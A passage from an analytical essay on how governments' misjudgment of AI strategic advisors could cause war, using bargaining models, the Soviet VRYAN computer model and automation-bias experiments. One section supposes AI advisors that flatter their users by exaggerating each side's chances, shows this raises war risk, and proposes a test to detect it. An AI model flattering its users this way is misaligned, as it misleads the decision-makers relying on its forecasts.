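Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that even fully rational states can fight, because a state may knowingly risk war to get better terms. Their model is easy to adapt to advisors.

Suppose a rival holds 30% of a disputed region and will attack unless it gets more. The rival would win half the time with an ordinary advisor and 60% of the time with a good one, and it knows which it has. Fighting would again lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the region, so the rival will accept 40% if its advisor is ordinary but insist on 50% if its advisor is good. The state can make one offer, and the table shows what each offer is worth to the state.

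| Share offered to the rival | Rival's advisor is ordinary | Rival's advisor is good |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Peace, 0.6 | War, 0.3 |
| 50% | Peace, 0.5 | Peace, 0.5 |

The lower offer is better if the chance that the rival has a good advisor is less than one in three. Suppose the evidence supports a chance of 54%, the intelligence chief's estimate after seeing the rival win three crises out of four. The state should then offer 50%, and there will be no war. If the chief underrates the advisor and puts the chance at 20%, the state will offer 40% and face a 54% chance of war. The state expects a value of 0.54 from this offer, but the actual expected value is about 0.44.

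The two sides' estimates stay within the limit in this example. If the rival has a good advisor, it puts its own chance at 60% and the state puts its own at 48%, for a total of 1.08. Both sides would have accepted a deal giving the rival 55% of the region, but the state offered too little because it thought the rival would probably accept. Misjudging an advisor can therefore lead to war at a much smaller error than in the first model.

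Fey and Ramsay object that a refusal would reveal the rival's strength, and the state would then want to improve its offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer with a model in which the rival could be weak, moderate or strong, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning a war. Suppose the state thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is strong and a one in three chance that it is moderate. Its best first offer is one that only a weak rival would accept. After a refusal, the chance that the rival is strong rises to 47%, but the state's best second offer is still too low for a strong rival, so the two go to war if the rival is strong.

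They also object that Fey and Ramsay let a state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In a version of the model where the satisfied state can always insist on more talks, war never happens, but the dissatisfied state never gains anything. A real government in the dissatisfied state's position might attack.

Fey and Ramsay accepted in 2007 that incomplete information might matter in ways other than through mutual optimism. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for war. By then the dispute was largely about whether mutual optimism should be called the cause. Slantchev and Tarar's model seems closer to a ministry's situation, because states can usually attack without their victim's consent.

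### Misplaced trust and outdated ratings

A state's rating of its own advisor determines how much weight officials give the advisor's warnings. In the earlier border example, reinforcing costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 10 if an attack comes. Suppose officials put the chance of attack at 5% and the advisor's forecast is 30%. The weighted average of the two passes the 10% threshold for reinforcing only if officials give the advisor's forecast more than a fifth of the weight.

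If the advisor deserves half the weight, the chance of attack is 17.5%. Officials who give it only a tenth will estimate 7.5% and not reinforce the border, saving 1 unit but accepting an average loss of 1.75. If the advisor deserves a tenth of the weight and gets half, they will spend 1 unit to avert an average loss of 0.75. Ignoring the sound warning is the worse mistake here, as it was for the Japanese cabinet in 1941, which heard its own institute forecast defeat. But overreacting would be worse than these figures suggest if the rival took the reinforcements for preparations to attack.

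Overrating a rival's advisor can lead a state to give up too much. In the table, a state that offers 50% to a rival with an ordinary advisor loses 0.1 for nothing. More seriously, a state might attack now because it thinks the rival's advisor will soon give it a decisive advantage. Fearon points out that an expected shift in power isn't enough to explain such a war, because the rising state could offer concessions to prevent it. But the rising state can't bind itself to honour them once it is stronger. A promise to limit an AI advisor would be especially hard to check, because the system needs little computing power and much of it is hidden.

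A rating can also be accurate when a state makes it but wrong by the time the state uses it. Suppose tests show a 25% chance that the rival has a good advisor, and each month there is a 5% chance that a rival without one gets one. The chance that the rival has a good advisor passes one in three during the third month, when the state should switch to the higher offer. After eight months it is 50%. If negotiators still rely on the 25% estimate, they will make the lower offer, which by then has an even chance of starting a war.

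### The same model on both sides

If both states use similar AI models, their advisors will probably share many errors. Whether this makes war more or less likely depends on the kind of error.

Suppose both advisors overrate tanks, and A has more tanks. Both will overestimate A's chance of winning and underestimate B's, so the errors largely cancel when A's estimate of its own chance is added to B's estimate of its own. If both advisors give A a 65% chance when the true chance is 50%, A expects a 65% chance of winning and B expects 35%. These still total 100%, so the states can settle, though B will get less than it could have demanded. The peace may not last if B later discovers the mistake.

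But if both advisors tell their users what they want to hear, A's advisor will exaggerate A's chances and B's advisor will exaggerate B's. These errors add up instead of cancelling. The table uses a standard deviation of 15 points for each state's error and, as before, costs of 0.1 each.

| How the two advisors' errors are related | Estimates pass the limit |
|---|---|
| Independent | 17% |
| Shared errors about which state would win (correlation 0.8) | 2% |
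| Shared tendency to flatter the user (correlation 0.8) | 24% |

Two advisors can also agree on the odds but both underestimate the cost of war. If they put each side's cost at 0.02 instead of 0.1, the limit falls from 1.2 to 1.04, so a much smaller disagreement can rule out a settlement. Buying the same model doesn't guarantee agreement, because each state will give it different secrets.

A ministry can test its advisor for flattery by giving it the same dispute twice, once as advisor to each side, and asking for that side's chance of prevailing. If the two estimates add up to much more than 100%, the advisor is flattering at least one side.

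### The KGB's computer model

Nobody has shown that a misjudged AI advisor caused a war. The closest well-documented case is the Soviet government's reliance on a computer for strategic judgments before modern AI, which did not end in war.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret US review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, describes a KGB program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack". The program was a model that combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on economic, military and political strength. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without such a model, and began using it in 1979. About 200 employees kept it up to date, and reports are said to have gone to the Politburo once a month.

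The program set American power at 100 and measured Soviet power against it. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet figure had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they couldn't guarantee the country's security. A partly redacted passage refers to a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the figure falling below 40.

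It is unclear how much any of this influenced the Politburo. The board found no evidence that the leaders had made contingency plans based on VRYAN, and the model apparently wasn't connected to any military plans. The board suspects it was still persuasive, since almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers and the model seemed to turn a confusing question into a number.

VRYAN's main weakness was that it inferred intentions from strength. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior. The program could measure superiority, but it could not show whether an American president would act on it. The board thinks an accurate model would have shown that Soviet forces were highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. VRYAN may therefore have been roughly right about the balance of forces while encouraging a badly wrong conclusion about the danger of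 an American attack. Its designers also reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War, which may have been a poor guide to a nuclear war.

Soviet leaders couldn't have told from a few years without an attack whether VRYAN's warnings were sound. The program was precise to single points on a scale of 100, but this didn't show how well anyone had tested the thresholds.

The Soviet fear of attack had other sources too. In a speech reported by History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and officers abroad had to look for signs of them. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, some historians rank the danger of the November 1983 scare second only to that of the Cuban missile crisis, while others find the scare much less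 dramatic.

American analysts misjudged what Soviet leaders believed. In May and August 1984, they declared that those leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed statements to the contrary as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that this confidence had never been justified. It quoted an earlier review on "perseveration", the tendency of early judgments to influence later ones even after the evidence has changed. The analysts did not change their official position until 1988, in an annex to another assessment.

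The board wanted analysts to give two estimates for each plausible interpretation: the chance that it was true and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. The same method works for judging a rival's advisor. In the disputed-region example, the state loses 0.2 if it treats a good advisor as ordinary and 0.1 if it treats an ordinary one as good. It should therefore make the higher offer whenever the chance that the rival's advisor is good is more than one in three, even if it thinks the advisor is probably ordinary.

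Horowitz (2026) argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is in that ability, the less likely it seems to adopt AI in dangerous ways. VRYAN supports this to some extent, since Soviet leaders would have had less reason to fear a score of 45 if they had been sure that enough of their missiles would survive.

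### How people respond to an advisor's rating

Experiments provide some evidence for the first step on the path, from a rating to a decision. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, and some could change their answers after getting advice from an AI system or a person. The researchers described some advisors as more competent than others.

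Horowitz and Kahn looked for two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is good. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Describing an advisor as highly competent also affected how people used its advice, so a misleading rating could plausibly cause misplaced trust.

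The experiment is much weaker evidence about a cabinet deciding whether to fight. Horowitz and Kahn justify surveying the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. That is reasonable for their task, but it means the results may not apply to leaders who have advisers, rivals and weeks to think. Someone can also check an aircraft's identity, while a forecast of a rival state's intentions may never resolve.

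Training may reduce the problem. After a later study of military cadets, Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could be effective against automation bias, though he thought the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces. But to judge how much to trust a particular forecast, an official needs a sound rating of the advisor on similar questions, not just a general awareness that AI makes mistakes.

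Even a perfect rating would leave part of the decision to human judgment. In the example of the disputed region, the state should make the higher offer if the chance that the rival has a good advisor exceeds one in three. That threshold assumes that the state's leaders consider the deaths and destruction of war equivalent to losing 0.1 of the region's value. If they consider them equivalent to losing 0.3, the threshold falls to one in five. Given a forecast of 25%, a government that chose 0.3 should make the higher offer and a government that chose 0.1 should make the lower one, even if both trusted the same advisor and agreed on every probability. A better advisor could estimate the number of deaths more accurately, but the leaders would still have to decide how much of the region was worth that many lives.
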